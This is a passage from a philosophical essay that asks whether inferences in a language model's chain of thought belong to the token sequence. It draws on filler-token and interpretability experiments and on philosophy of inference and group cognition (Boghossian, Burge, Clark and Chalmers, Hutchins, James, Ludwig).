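| Give a letter in the name of an unnamed city or element | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a short series of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler made of dots, numbers in order or the alphabet helped about equally, but scrambled numbers or letters helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help.

When DeepSeek V3 had to add two recalled numbers, the logit lens showed the first number at the early dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were there but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

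To test whether the model used these states, the researchers paired questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the cached states at the dots from the first question into the second. On average, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's predictions for the second, and the model gave that answer in 13 per cent of cases. In a similar test with two recalled facts, copying the states at only the 12 dots where the first fact was readable produced 93 per cent of the effect of copying them all. The states at the dots therefore influence the answer, but the model's low rate of switching to the first question's answer suggests that it also uses other positions.

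Brauer and colleagues also recovered the intermediate values without knowing them in advance. They collected the most prominent tokens from the hidden states at the dots and gave the list to another language model, which identified the right values in 82 to 94 per cent of cases. That model often inferred the values from related words in the list, so these figures overstate how directly the values can be read.

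A task with a series of equations shows how filler differs from written reasoning. If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, then 3da − 79 is 164, and the intermediate values are 102, 81 and 243. Without filler, these values appeared in successive layers at the position where the model had to answer. With filler, they appeared in the same order up the layers but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its working, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler therefore seems to give the model more positions for the same computation it uses to answer immediately. This comparison is only suggestive because it rests on charts for a single task.

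Some of the benefit of filler may not come from hidden reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a setting where filler helped even though the improvement couldn't have come from computation about the particular question. The researchers suggest that filler may also help by changing how the network distributes its attention.

### Filler adds positions but not depth

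Three hundred dots give an 80-layer network 300 × 80 = 24,000 extra layer computations, but the network can process the dots in parallel because they are all known in advance. Information also moves up a layer each time it passes from one dot to another, so no series of dependent layer computations can be longer than 80. With 300 written tokens, the series could be 24,000 long, because each result can re-enter the first layer as the next token.

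A model can also generate the dots itself. When Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 to do this, it did so in 71 per cent of attempts. In those attempts, 25 dots raised its accuracy on the equations from 29 to 39 per cent. Each generated dot goes back to the first layer, but it carries no result because it is the same dot whatever the network has computed.

Filler can help with dependent steps if the network already has enough layers for them. The equations above take only four operations, and two or three look-ups may also fit. Filler can't replace written results when a problem needs more dependent steps than the layers can provide. The standard example is composing ever longer lists of permutations. A network with a polynomial number of filler tokens stays within the complexity class TC0, and theorists think this problem lies outside it.

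*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves the limit without that assumption for one idealised kind of transformer, using the task of telling whether a string contains an even number of 1s. A chain of written steps need only grow in proportion to the string's length, while a chain of dots must grow faster than any polynomial in that length. The proof doesn't apply directly to real transformers, which can spread their attention more widely, but in a small experiment dots didn't help a trained transformer handle longer strings either.

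Wang defines the computation hypothesis in terms of serial computing but cites Pfau and colleagues' dots as its most direct support, even though dots add only parallel computing. A row of dots and a written chain of the same length may take about the same amount of computing and still differ greatly in what they let the network do.

### Wang's own comparison

Wang also compared written steps, changes to hidden states, and extra sampling or search, using the same amount of compute for each. On school mathematics, changing hidden states scored 1.9 points above the next best method. Written steps led by 2.3 points on questions that required a written plan for finding documents, and extra sampling or search led by 3.4 on harder mathematics where search helped. No method was clearly best on programming.

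In another test, Wang either damaged the text and preserved the relevant hidden states, or did the reverse. The model scored 4.9 points higher on school mathematics when the hidden states were preserved, but 1.9 points higher on the questions with a written plan when the text was preserved.

The results support Wang's view that no single explanation covers every task. They are weaker evidence for treating hidden states as the default, because the differences are small and Wang decided beforehand which explanation each kind of task should favour and built the planning task so that success depended on the text. The results also do not show whether that task or the school mathematics is more typical of what people use models for.

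### Which tasks need the text

*To CoT or Not to CoT?* combined results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, and found that written steps helped mainly with mathematics and logic. On the exam questions in MMLU, models did almost as well without them, unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

Long calculations are the strongest evidence that an inference can belong to the whole sequence. The model can't do them without writing intermediate results, and changing a written number predictably changes what follows. The model therefore reaches the answer by using the text it has written, and no single pass performs the whole calculation.

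The case is much weaker for questions the model could have answered at once. The written steps may still influence its answer, as the inserted mistakes showed, but the model doesn't need them to reach it. Like a unanimous court, whose verdict is the same as each judge's, such a chain reaches a conclusion its parts could have reached alone, so there is no reason to attribute a separate judgment to the whole.

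Silent corrections create a different problem for the view that a sequence judges whatever its text asserts. On that view, the sequence would accept an argument and then reject its conclusion without giving up any of the premises. A group that uses List and Pettit's straw-vote procedure notices such a conflict and decides what to revise. A model that openly rejects a flawed step does something similar, at least in its text, but one that corrects itself silently leaves the contradiction unresolved. At least in mathematics and programming, where these failures were most common, we can't simply treat what the text asserts as the sequence's judgments.

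Filler text contains no statements. When Kimi K2.5 generates its own dots and then solves the equations, it produces a chain in the full sense. The work is spread over several passes, but none of it is written in the dots. If that inference belongs to the sequence, the sequence has to include the passes and their hidden states as well as the tokens. Even then, the inference may not require the sequence, because a single pass can sometimes solve the same equations without any dots.

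## Who draws the conclusion when reasoning is spread over steps or people

Someone who multiplies two large numbers on paper has reasoned her way to the product, although no single step yields it. If twelve people each think of one word of a sentence, nobody has thought the sentence. Between these extremes, when a crew works out its ship's position together, it is much less obvious who, if anyone, has drawn the conclusion. To sort such cases, we need an account of what it takes to draw a conclusion.

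### More than one thought after another

In the main example of *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) remembers in the morning that it rained the night before, and he knows that if it rained, the streets are wet. He concludes that they are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly.

The first two thoughts caused the third, but that isn't enough to make it a conclusion. In an example Boghossian borrows from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, a man sees Aline, which makes him drop his coffee, and he then notices a stain on his shirt. His belief that he sees Aline helped to cause his belief about the shirt, but he didn't infer one from the other. A more direct causal connection isn't enough either. In Boghossian's second example, a habitually gloomy man thinks "I am having so much fun", and this always makes him think of all the suffering in the world, but he doesn't infer the second thought from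 the first.

Boghossian's explanation, adapted from the logician Gottlob Frege, is that the gloomy man doesn't regard his first thought as a reason to accept the second. To infer, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw it because of that. Boghossian calls this the taking condition. The thinker can be wrong about the support, since people who reason badly are still reasoning.

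The condition would explain why nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. The theorem follows from the axioms, but an ordinary person who hasn't seen a proof can't take them to support it, so she would be guessing if she concluded it directly from them. The condition would also explain how a mathematician's inference can differ in kind from a scientist's. A mathematician should worry if she learns that her premises only make her conclusion probable, while a scientist may have meant only that.

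Under Boghossian's definition, inference ends with the thinker judging that the conclusion is true. Wright (2012), commenting on the paper, points out that people also infer from suppositions, and even from claims they think are false, for instance when looking for a consequence that would refute one. A detective who asks what would follow if the butler were innocent may draw many inferences without believing any of the premises or conclusions. Boghossian accepts that his account should cover such cases, so a thinker can draw an inference without holding the beliefs that would normally go with it.

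### The Tortoise's extra premises

It is hard to say what taking is. Treating it as the belief that these premises support this conclusion, which is the obvious answer, can lead to the regress that Lewis Carroll (1895) described in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*.

Carroll's Tortoise accepts two premises from Euclid: (A) things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He challenges Achilles to make him accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but asks why A, B and C together oblige him to accept Z. So Achilles has to add (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later they are still adding steps and have written down a thousand and one.

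Philosophers usually conclude that a reasoner must at some point move from premises to conclusion without first adding a premise that the move is allowed. If taking the premises to support the conclusion were a belief that served as a further premise, every inference would need infinitely many premises. Boghossian considers whether this belief could instead work in the background. But the account would then have to distinguish a background belief from one on which someone bases her conclusion, and basing is what it was supposed to explain.

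Such a belief may also be too sophisticated for many reasoners. A boy playing hide-and-seek sees his friend's bicycle against a tree, thinks his friend wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, and looks behind the hedge. He seems to be reasoning, but he may have no concept of a premise. Boghossian raises the same objection to Pettit's requirement that a reasoner have beliefs about how propositions are related.

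Boghossian then tries the idea that inferring is following a rule. A woman whose rule is to answer every email at once treats each new email as a reason to write a reply, which looks like the taking we want. However, following the rule seems to involve thinking that this is an email, that the rule says to answer emails at once, and that she should therefore answer it. That is itself an inference, so the explanation is circular. In 2012 he saw no way to avoid this circularity and proposed treating rule-following as something that can't be analysed further.

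In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), Boghossian is more hopeful. He says there are two regresses, one about how a thinker comes to take the premises as support and one about how that taking leads to the conclusion. For the first, he appeals to intuition. He says it strikes us, without any inference, that whenever "p" and "if p then q" are true, q must be true. For the second, he gives the example of a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right. Her general intention controls each stroke without her deducing what it requires.

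The tennis player is a good answer to the regress, but Boghossian's critics can also use the example. If a general intention can guide a stroke without further thought about what supports what, perhaps premises can lead to a conclusion in the same way.

### Inference without the taking condition

McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, argue that we should drop the taking condition. Someone who knows that she left her keys in either her bag or her jacket, rules out the jacket and concludes that they are in the bag has clearly done something, not just undergone a change of belief. But McHugh and Way doubt that a separate attitude, that her premises support her conclusion, helped to bring this about. To play that role, the attitude would have to be rational, and it's hard to see where it could come from. A detective who believes that fingerprints on a weapon support the butler's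 guilt has presumably inferred this from some general principle about fingerprints, and that inference would need its own attitude about support.

McHugh and Way also examine the main evidence for the taking condition. It would be very odd to conclude from your horoscope that you will pass a test while judging that horoscopes are no guide to test results. Ulf Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, is one of the philosophers who have pressed for an explanation of such facts. The taking condition offers one, because if inferring requires you to take your premises to support your conclusion, you would be contradicting yourself about whether the horoscope supports yours. McHugh and Way reply that inferring requires only that you not think the premises fail to support the conclusion, so you needn't have any opinion about whether they do.

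They compare this to believing something while thinking that there is no reason to believe it, which is just as odd. Yet believing something can't require the further belief that there is a reason for it, because that belief would require another, and so on forever. The oddness must have some other source, which could also explain the horoscope.

Broome (2012) sets the taking condition aside because of practical reasoning. Suppose someone intends to visit Paris and therefore forms the intention to buy a ticket. She is reasoning, but Broome thinks this is plainly not because she takes the proposition that she will visit Paris to support the proposition that she will buy a ticket. On his account, to reason is to apply a rule to the contents of one's attitudes, which produces the content of a new attitude.

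Hilary Kornblith has an even less demanding account of reasoning. A nesting piping plover pretends to have a broken wing to draw predators away, but stops doing so for an animal it has learned is harmless. Kornblith counts this as reasoning because the bird's stored information and its present perception interact because of their contents. Boghossian replies that the same is true of the gloomy man, whose thought about suffering also depends on the content of his thought about fun.

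This dispute may be partly about a word. Boghossian says he is picking out the notion of inference that matters for assessing people's rationality. Someone who infers in this sense makes the premises her reason for believing the conclusion, so her belief can rest on good or bad reasons, and she is responsible for having reasoned well or badly. He therefore excludes plovers, the visual system and calculators, but includes the boy playing hide-and-seek and quick conclusions like the one about the wet streets. In such cases people don't notice taking the premises to support the conclusion, so he says they do it tacitly, in the way that someone unlocks a phone by rules she no longer thinks about but can recall when the phone doesn't respond. This is plausible for the phone, but allowing tacit taking makes the condition harder to test, because finding no sign of taking in someone's conscious thoughts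 no longer counts against it.

Mark Richard accepts that people are responsible for their inferences but denies that this requires them to perform each one. In his example, a light won't go on, and it occurs to a man that he probably pulled out a wire when he changed the bulb. The man doesn't know how he reached this thought, but he can check it and keep or reject it. Richard compares him to a company's head of quality control, who didn't make the goods but is responsible for letting faulty ones out. Boghossian objects that, on Richard's account, the man is responsible for keeping the belief but not for the reasoning that led to it.

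### Holding a long deduction together

These accounts all leave open how much of an argument a thinker has to have in mind at once. When an argument has two premises, someone evidently needs to have both in mind. If I know only that it rained and you know only that rain makes the streets wet, neither of us can conclude anything about the streets until one of us tells the other. But nobody can think of every line of a hundred-page proof at once.

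René Descartes dealt with this problem in his *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, which he abandoned around 1628. He distinguished intuition, in which the mind grasps a truth clearly and all at once, from deduction, in which it moves from one truth to another. He wrote that we can know the last link of a long chain connects to the first without seeing all the links at once, provided we remember having looked at each in turn. The certainty of deduction therefore depends partly on memory, which is fallible. To reduce this dependence, Descartes recommended that someone who has worked out how A is related to B, B to C, C to D and D to E go through the series repeatedly, until she passes from A to E so quickly that she hardly relies on memory and seems to see the whole series at once.

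This treats a single act of understanding as the ideal and a long deduction as second best, though able to approach it. The advice may work for five terms, but it can't work for the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

In *Content Preservation* (1993), the philosopher Tyler Burge argued that relying on memory in a long proof needs no remedy. Memory sometimes supplies a premise, as when a mathematician reasons that a lemma is probably true because she remembers proving it yesterday and her memory is usually good. If memory always worked this way, every proof too long to grasp at once would rest partly on evidence about the mathematician's past, and nobody could know the theorem such a proof establishes by pure reasoning. Burge thinks that memory normally just preserves an earlier result and whatever justification it had, without adding a reason of its own. The mathematician's memory has to work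 properly for her to complete the proof, but the proof doesn't include this as a premise.

Burge seems right about a proof that someone works through in an afternoon. His view is harder to accept when she has long forgotten how she proved the lemma, because she can then say little in its defence except that she remembers it. This is Descartes's worry, since she can no longer check whether the justification is still there.

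Even the taking condition can be met one step at a time, without a single act of the kind Descartes wanted. At line 53 the mathematician takes lines 40 and 52 to support what she writes next, and at line 54 she does the same with two other lines. She meets the condition throughout, although she never has a thought in which the axioms by themselves seem to support the theorem. Only the material for each individual step has to be in one mind at the same time.

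Burge extended his view to what people tell one another. If a colleague tells a mathematician that a lemma holds, and she has no reason for doubt, she is entitled to build on it without first collecting evidence that he is reliable. His words can preserve a result for her much as her own memory would. A proof can therefore pass through several people without creating a new thinker. The person who writes the last line knows the theorem, partly thanks to the others, and so does anyone she tells.

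### Multiplying on paper

David Rumelhart and colleagues, who studied networks of simple units as models of thought, pointed out in 1986 that hardly anyone can look at 343 × 822 and see the answer. It's easy with a pencil, because you can multiply 343 by 2, by 20 and by 800, write down 686, 6,860 and 274,400, and add them to get 281,946. Each row takes smaller steps. For the third, you start with 8 × 3 = 24, write 4 and carry 2, then work out 8 × 4 = 32 and add the 2.

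A person multiplying 343 by 822 on paper works with a few digits at a time. She never grasps both numbers together and sees that their product is 281,946, and most of her thoughts along the way would be the same in some quite different calculation. People still readily say that she worked it out. She wanted to know the product and chose a way to find it. At every step she draws a small conclusion from the figures in front of her, and she can tell what each is for. When she reaches the last line, she believes it as the answer to her original question, and if it's wrong because she forgot to carry, the mistake is hers.

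She doesn't need to understand why the method works. Many people don't know why they shift the second row one place to the left, but they take it that following these steps gives the product. Boghossian allows for this when he describes a grade of inference in which the thinker sees that the premises support the conclusion without knowing the principle behind it.

The sheet of paper preserves her earlier steps, as preservative memory does for the mathematician in Burge's account. Writing down the 2 instead of carrying it in her head makes no difference to whose reasoning it is. The one obvious difference is that she has to look at what she wrote, and philosophers disagree about how much that matters.

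### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine two people who hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in the notebook and sets off too.

Clark and Chalmers claim that Otto, like Inga, already believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up. They argue from what was later called the parity principle: if we would readily call a process cognitive if it happened inside the head, then it is part of the person's thinking even when it happens outside. They also set conditions, which Otto meets: he always has the notebook with him, can easily get at its contents, automatically trusts what he finds, and put the information there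 because he had once accepted it.

A more cautious description is that Otto at first believes only that the address is in his notebook, and forms a belief about where the museum is after he reads the address there. Clark and Chalmers find this needlessly complicated, since nobody insists that Inga only believes that the address is somewhere in her memory. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, their best-known critics, answer that something can be closely connected to a person's thinking without being part of it.

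For the question of who draws the conclusion, the disagreement makes surprisingly little difference. If Clark and Chalmers are right, Otto decides to walk to 53rd Street on the strength of a belief he had all along. If their critics are right, he needs one more premise, about what the notebook says. Both descriptions have Otto reasoning. Neither has the notebook believing anything, and neither introduces a third party made up of Otto and the notebook that knows things Otto doesn't. (Clark and Chalmers do say that Otto himself extends beyond his skin, but he is still Otto.)

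### Fixing a ship's position

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins spent months aboard a US Navy ship he calls the *Palau*, and his *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) describes how its crew tracked its position near land. A sailor on each side of the ship sighted landmarks through a telescopic instrument and telephoned the direction of each one, its bearing, to a recorder, who wrote it in a log for the plotter. The plotter drew each bearing on the chart as a line through its landmark. The ship was somewhere on every line, so its position was where the lines crossed. The team repeated the procedure a few minutes later.

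In the ship's navigation team that Hutchins describes, sailors on the wings of the bridge took bearings but couldn't see the chart, where someone else plotted them. Hutchins argues that the team as a whole had cognitive properties that its members lacked, and that understanding the computation requires following the figures from instrument to telephone to log to chart.

This is hard to dispute as a description of how the Navy finds out where its ships are. But the plotter ends up believing that the ship is at the point he has marked, and he regards the bearings as showing this. He relies on his shipmates for his premises, as Burge's mathematician relies on a colleague for a lemma. The three bearing lines usually form a small triangle, so he can tell from a large one that a bearing is off. No member produced the fix alone, but at least one drew the conclusion. A superior who accepts it is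 in the position of Richard's head of quality control.

Hutchins tells another story that fits his view better. Once, as the *Palau* was coming into harbour, her gyrocompass failed. The sailors could then measure the direction of a landmark only relative to the ship's bow, so somebody had to convert each reading:

true bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation

Deviation is the error caused by the ship's own magnetism, and variation is the angle between magnetic north and true north. Three of these four numbers are the same for all landmarks sighted at one moment, so some ways of organising the additions are better than others. The plotter and the recorder were somewhat confused at first, but after a few dozen bearings they had settled into a steady way of dividing up the sums, which according to Hutchins neither had planned.

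Here the group arrived at a result that no member had in mind, but it isn't clear that this result was a conclusion. An arrangement can work well without any person or group judging that it does. For example, people who cut across a lawn produce an efficient network of paths without planning it, because each of them tends to walk where the grass is already worn, and no one supposes that the walkers jointly inferred where the paths should go.

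### Twelve men and a sentence

In *The Principles of Psychology*, William James (1890) imagines twelve men who are each told one word of a twelve-word sentence. Each man thinks of his word as hard as he can, but whether the men stand in a row or a bunch, James writes, "nowhere will there be a consciousness of the whole sentence".

James was arguing against the theory that a person's mental states consist of smaller mental states. Its defenders held that someone who has an idea of *a* and an idea of *b* has an idea of *a* and *b* together. James compares this to the schoolchild's mistake of thinking that a² + b² equals (a + b)². In an idea of both, whatever knows *a* also knows *b*, which is not the case when the two ideas are separate.

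He supports this with the general claim that things combine only in their effects on something else. Muscle fibres can pull together because they are all attached to the same tendon. If they were cut loose, each could contract as hard as before, but they would have no joint effect. A statue is one thing to a spectator but may be just a lot of marble to an ant crawling over it. So if a hundred feelings ever gave rise to a consciousness of the whole group, that consciousness would be a new, hundred-and-first feeling.

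This shows that the twelve men lack someone who takes in all the words. If each writes his word on a board and a passer-by reads it, the passer-by has the thought of the whole sentence. If they say their words aloud in order, all twelve can have that thought by the end. The *Palau*'s chart collects the bearings as the board collects the words, and the plotter reads the chart as the passer-by reads the board.

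James was sure that phrases like "public opinion" and "the spirit of the age" are only symbolic, and that no one thinks they name a further consciousness. His argument doesn't quite prove that no such consciousness exists. He grants that a hundred feelings might, by some law of nature, trigger a hundred-and-first, and he thinks that a person's conscious state corresponds to the activity of many brain cells taken as a whole. He rules out only that a thought could consist of other thoughts. A group mind would therefore have to be a new fact in addition to its members' thoughts, and we would need separate evidence for it.

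James's argument is also about consciousness. He says that a feeling has to be felt, so a hundred feelings can't secretly be one. It's less clear that a judgement has to be felt. Someone who thinks judging mainly means having certain effects on what one says and does could accept everything James says about tendons and reply that many people together can have those effects on the world.

### Ludwig against Theiner

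Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010), in *Recognizing group cognition*, start from Clark and Chalmers. They see no reason why several people couldn't form a cognitive system if Otto and his notebook can form one that is larger than Otto's brain. They extend the parity principle to groups, so that a process carried out by a group is cognitive if we would accept it as cognitive in one head.

Kirk Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, replies that arguments of this kind are either invalid or circular. When we say that a group solved a problem, we need only mean that several agents brought about the solution. If four people carry a piano upstairs, they all take part in one carrying, but there is no fifth carrier, even if none of them could have lifted the piano alone. In the same way, when the crew of the *Palau* fixed the ship's position, its members achieved this together,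 and the crew was not an additional navigator.

Ludwig's point exposes a gap in the parity argument. If one person did all the work of fixing a position in their head, we would call it thinking because it would be that person's thinking. When a crew divides the work, the same operations still occur, but the argument leaves open whether they still belong to a single thinker. The gap doesn't matter in Otto's case, because Otto is the thinker throughout.

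The best evidence on Theiner's side concerns memory. Psychologists who study long-married couples have recorded conversations in which two people recall something neither could recall alone. In one, a wife can't remember the title of a musical they saw, but she names the singer, and her husband then remembers the title. Theiner and colleagues prefer to argue from particular capacities like this, which psychologists already study in individuals, rather than from a general definition of cognition. They also stress that a group's abilities often aren't a simple sum of its members' abilities. For example, living apart wouldn't change a couple's total weight, but it might change what they can remember together.

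This does show that organisation matters. But William Wimsatt, who devised the test of whether a property is a simple sum of the parts' contributions, accepted that a property can fail it and still be completely explained by the parts and their arrangement. A clock keeps time only if its wheels are in the right places, and the wheels and their placement explain everything it does. *Group-Level Cognition* distinguishes the claim that a group has a psychology from the social manifestation thesis, that individuals have psychological abilities that appear only in groups. In the couple's case, the second view is that the husband remembers the title, and can do so when his wife is there to prompt him. This seems the more natural account, since he ends up with the title in mind.

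Goldstone and Theiner (2017), in *The Multiple Interactive Levels of Cognition (MILCS) perspective on group cognition*, instead look for mechanisms that occur both within a person and across people. One is lateral inhibition, a way of choosing among options in which support for each option suppresses support for the others until the strongest wins. Groups of brain cells compete this way, and so do honeybee scouts looking for a nest site. The scouts dance to advertise the site they have found and butt scouts that are dancing for another. If one model fits both, it would be arbitrary to call the process decision-making in the brain but not in the swarm.

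That is a good reason to study brains and swarms with the same tools. But it leaves Ludwig's question open, because a person draws her own conclusions; the lateral inhibition in her head doesn't draw them for her. On Boghossian's account, she does it by taking some of her beliefs to support another. A group that has lateral inhibition therefore shares with her something that is at most part of how she decides.

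Ludwig therefore seems to have the stronger argument about who draws the conclusion, at least for the examples the two sides have mostly discussed. Group-level research is still useful if he is right, because anyone who wants to know why some couples remember better together than others has to study couples.

### Where the subject is evident

In another case, employees vote on whether to give up a pay rise. Under the premise-based procedure, their company accepts the sacrifice even though every one of them rejects it.

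| Case | Where the results come together | Who believes the conclusion | Who can notice a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying on paper | In one person's thoughts, a few digits at a time | She does | She can |
| Otto's notebook | In Otto's thoughts | Otto | Otto, if the address turns out wrong |
| The *Palau*'s position | On the chart in front of the plotter | The plotter and those he tells | The plotter, when the lines don't nearly meet |
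| Twelve men, one word each | Nowhere | Nobody | Nobody |
| Employees voting on premises | In a count of votes | No employee | Unclear |

The number of steps doesn't explain why the reasoner is easy to identify in some cases and not in others. Long multiplication is an easy case, yet it takes more steps than the employees' three votes. It also matters little whether intermediate results stay in someone's head, since some of the easy cases involve paper, notebooks and charts. The reasoner can be clear even when people divide the work, as on the *Palau*.

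In the first three cases, someone receives the separate results, takes them to support a conclusion, draws it, and can go back over the steps if it looks wrong. Nobody does this for the twelve men, and nothing else does either. The company's case is hard because part of this does happen: a rule combines the votes into a verdict, and money comes out of the employees' pay. The clerk who counts the votes believes that the company has accepted the sacrifice, but he needn't believe that the sacrifice is justified, and no employee does.

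On Ludwig's approach, several agents would make the decision, but nobody would believe its conclusion. List and Pettit would say that the company itself can believe it, if it is organised to keep its judgements consistent over time. The last column of the table is probably the best place to look for a difference between these descriptions. When the woman with the pencil gets an impossible product, she treats it as her problem and looks for the mistake. The employees can all see that their company has accepted something they reject, but under a fixed rule that isn't an error. If they ask which premise the company should give up, and change its position as a result, the company's conduct at least partly resembles hers.

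## Whether the evidence supports attitudes held by the whole sequence

When a model multiplies 8,493 by 7 in writing, its text looks much like the working of the woman with pencil and paper. She is clearly the one reasoning in her case, because she wants the product, reads each figure and believes the last line. On the view that the whole sequence holds attitudes, the sequence of tokens does the reasoning in the model's case.

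The argument for that view had four premises: no single pass draws the inference; the whole sequence does; if a whole draws an inference that none of its parts draws, the inference belongs to the whole; and whatever draws an inference holds the attitudes in it.

Philosophers have begun to write about chains of thought, but they mostly ask whether these are reasoning at all. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, think the answer depends partly on how demanding an account of reasoning one accepts. The c:o/re workshop report *Who Is About to Reason in Science?* comes closer to the present question, saying that it has become hard to know who reasons. Nobody seems to have argued in print for or against treating the token sequence as the reasoner, or to have applied List and Pettit's theory to it, which means that much of the argument on both sides has to be new.

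### What a single pass fails to do

The premise that no single pass draws the inference can mean either that no pass gets from the question to the answer by itself or that no pass infers anything.

The experiments support only the more modest reading. Models trained on two invented facts could not combine them in a single pass, and every model tested on natural facts failed at some number of hops. But when a model composes permutations in writing, each pass combines the running product with one more permutation. Opus 4.5 also seems to have completed at least the later stages of a short sum at one position. If such steps count as inferences, models complete many inferences within single passes, and a chain joins these small inferences into a large one.

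One could deny that these count as inferences made by the whole sequence. McHugh and Way call inference a personal-level phenomenon, something a person does rather than something that merely happens inside her. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager 2026) applies the same distinction to language models, using sight as an example. The visual system has to infer what is in front of someone from an ambiguous image, but a person who sees a chair has not herself inferred that there is a chair. A system can therefore have an ability that involves inference without itself inferring anything.

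This point about passes is fair, but it also applies to sequences. If retrieving Ono's name after "John Lennon, whose spouse is" is mere processing, a series of such retrievals may just be more processing. The argument works only if sequences meet a single standard of inference that passes don't. A demanding standard like Boghossian's is hard for either to meet, while a looser one would count many passes as inferences too. One can still defend the claim that, for many questions, no single pass completes the whole inference, although single passes may complete parts of it.

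The experiments tested models that had only the question, whereas a pass near the end of a chain also has the written steps. Suppose the model has already written that Lennon performed *Imagine* and that Ono was his spouse. To continue "So the spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a pass only has to replace a description with a name. That pass may well draw the inference from the two facts to the answer, although no pass found both facts and combined them unaided.

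### Where the text carries the result

The best evidence that the sequence draws the inference comes from long calculations, where changing a carried digit changes the product as arithmetic requires. There is little evidence for this where models give the same answer without generating the steps.

Other findings count against the general claim that written steps are reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that a model's performance barely drops when researchers cut out half of its reasoning steps. Millière and Buckner describe a more awkward result for the claim, that models can do better after training on invalid or nonsensical traces. They contrast this with a person writing out a proof, who uses each line as a key input to the next.

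These results show that one can't assume the answer depends on the text. They do not undermine the cases where researchers changed a number and followed its effects. Even if half of a text is dispensable, the other half may still contribute, since an editor can often halve a wordy proof and leave it valid.

Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, gives a more general reason to take the text seriously, arguing that the success of language models is evidence that natural language is a medium of thought. He says that only AI systems trained extensively on language reason well across many subjects, and he attributes this to how much detail language leaves out. All of *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, not much more than thirty seconds of a very poor video call. In a note added in May 2026, he writes that reasoning models support his conclusions. His argument may explain why words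 are a good format for intermediate results, but it can't show that a particular model used a particular sentence to reach its answer.

Even where the answer depends on the text, that dependence may not amount to inference. The ICML talk abstract *“Reasoning” models, philosophy of inference, and artificial epistemic agency* raises this objection to research on faithfulness, which mostly looks at inputs and outputs. Philosophers have tended to ask whether a thinker draws her conclusion because of how she interprets the evidence. The difference matters because one thought can lead to another without inference, as when Boghossian's gloomy man moves from thinking about fun to thinking about suffering.

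Millière and Buckner use a distinction from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Some transitions depend on their particular contents, as when a model continues "Curiosity killed the" with "cat". Others follow a procedure that works for any contents, like the rule that leads from p and "if p then q" to q. The gloomy man's transition is of the first kind. The model that received a false carry probably had no ready-made association between that digit and 59,471, yet it produced the number that the altered steps required. By this intermediate standard, the chain drew an inference, at least when the model wasn't taking shortcuts. These experiments don't settle whether anything in the chain took the premises to support the conclusion, as Boghossian requires.

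### The final-pass objection

Even if a chain draws an inference that no pass could have drawn from the question alone, one of its passes may still hold the conclusion, because some pass has to write the answer. The pass that writes "Yoko" has access to the question, the written steps and the cached results of all the earlier passes, and it gives her name a high probability. If a pass can hold any attitude, this one seems to hold that Ono is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*. The chain would then resemble the crew of the *Palau*, whose plotter believes the position he has marked, rather than the company whose employees all reject its decision. This objection is obvious, but it doesn't seem to have appeared in print.

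In *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2026) ask when an agent, meaning a language model connected to tools and memory, keeps a stable identity. An agent might have its name in view at one moment, its role at the next and its safety rules at a third, without ever having all three in view when it chooses an action. Perrier and Bennett therefore distinguish occurrence, in which each part is present at some moment, from co-instantiation, in which all the parts are present at the same moment. Co-instantiation implies occurrence, but not the reverse. James's twelve men, who have one word each, have a sentence only in the sense of occurrence.

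They count an item in the text as active when it is part of the model's current context and can affect what the model does next. They don't apply this definition to chains of thought, but doing so favours the objection. As long as the chain fits into the context, every earlier line is active at the last pass, so all the premises are available together when the model states the conclusion.

The best reply uses a long computation, such as composing a long list of permutations in writing. The last pass only has to apply the last permutation to the order already written. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, no network of fixed depth could work out the final order in one parallel pass for lists of every length.

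If the list is long enough, the last pass also could not check a proposed answer against it. Five objects have only 120 possible orders, so if a network could check one order, 120 copies of it could check them all in parallel. The copy that found a match would identify the answer, so together the copies would have derived it. The last pass therefore gives a result that it could neither derive nor verify from the original problem.

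However, the last pass has the chain as well as the list, and a chain is much easier to check than to produce. Each running product should follow from the one before it and the next permutation, and a network can test this at every position in parallel. Attention can then carry any sign of an error to the last position. Much of the checking would happen at earlier positions, and the network would have to learn to do it in training, but the theorems don't rule out such checking.

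Even if no such check takes place, the reply only shows that the last pass lacks the grounds for the conclusion. A mathematician can believe a lemma she accepted from a colleague without being able to prove it. The long computation is therefore evidence that the passes carry out the derivation together and that none carries it out alone, but not that there is a belief which no pass has. And Ludwig's piano example shows that several things can do something together without there being a further thing that does it.

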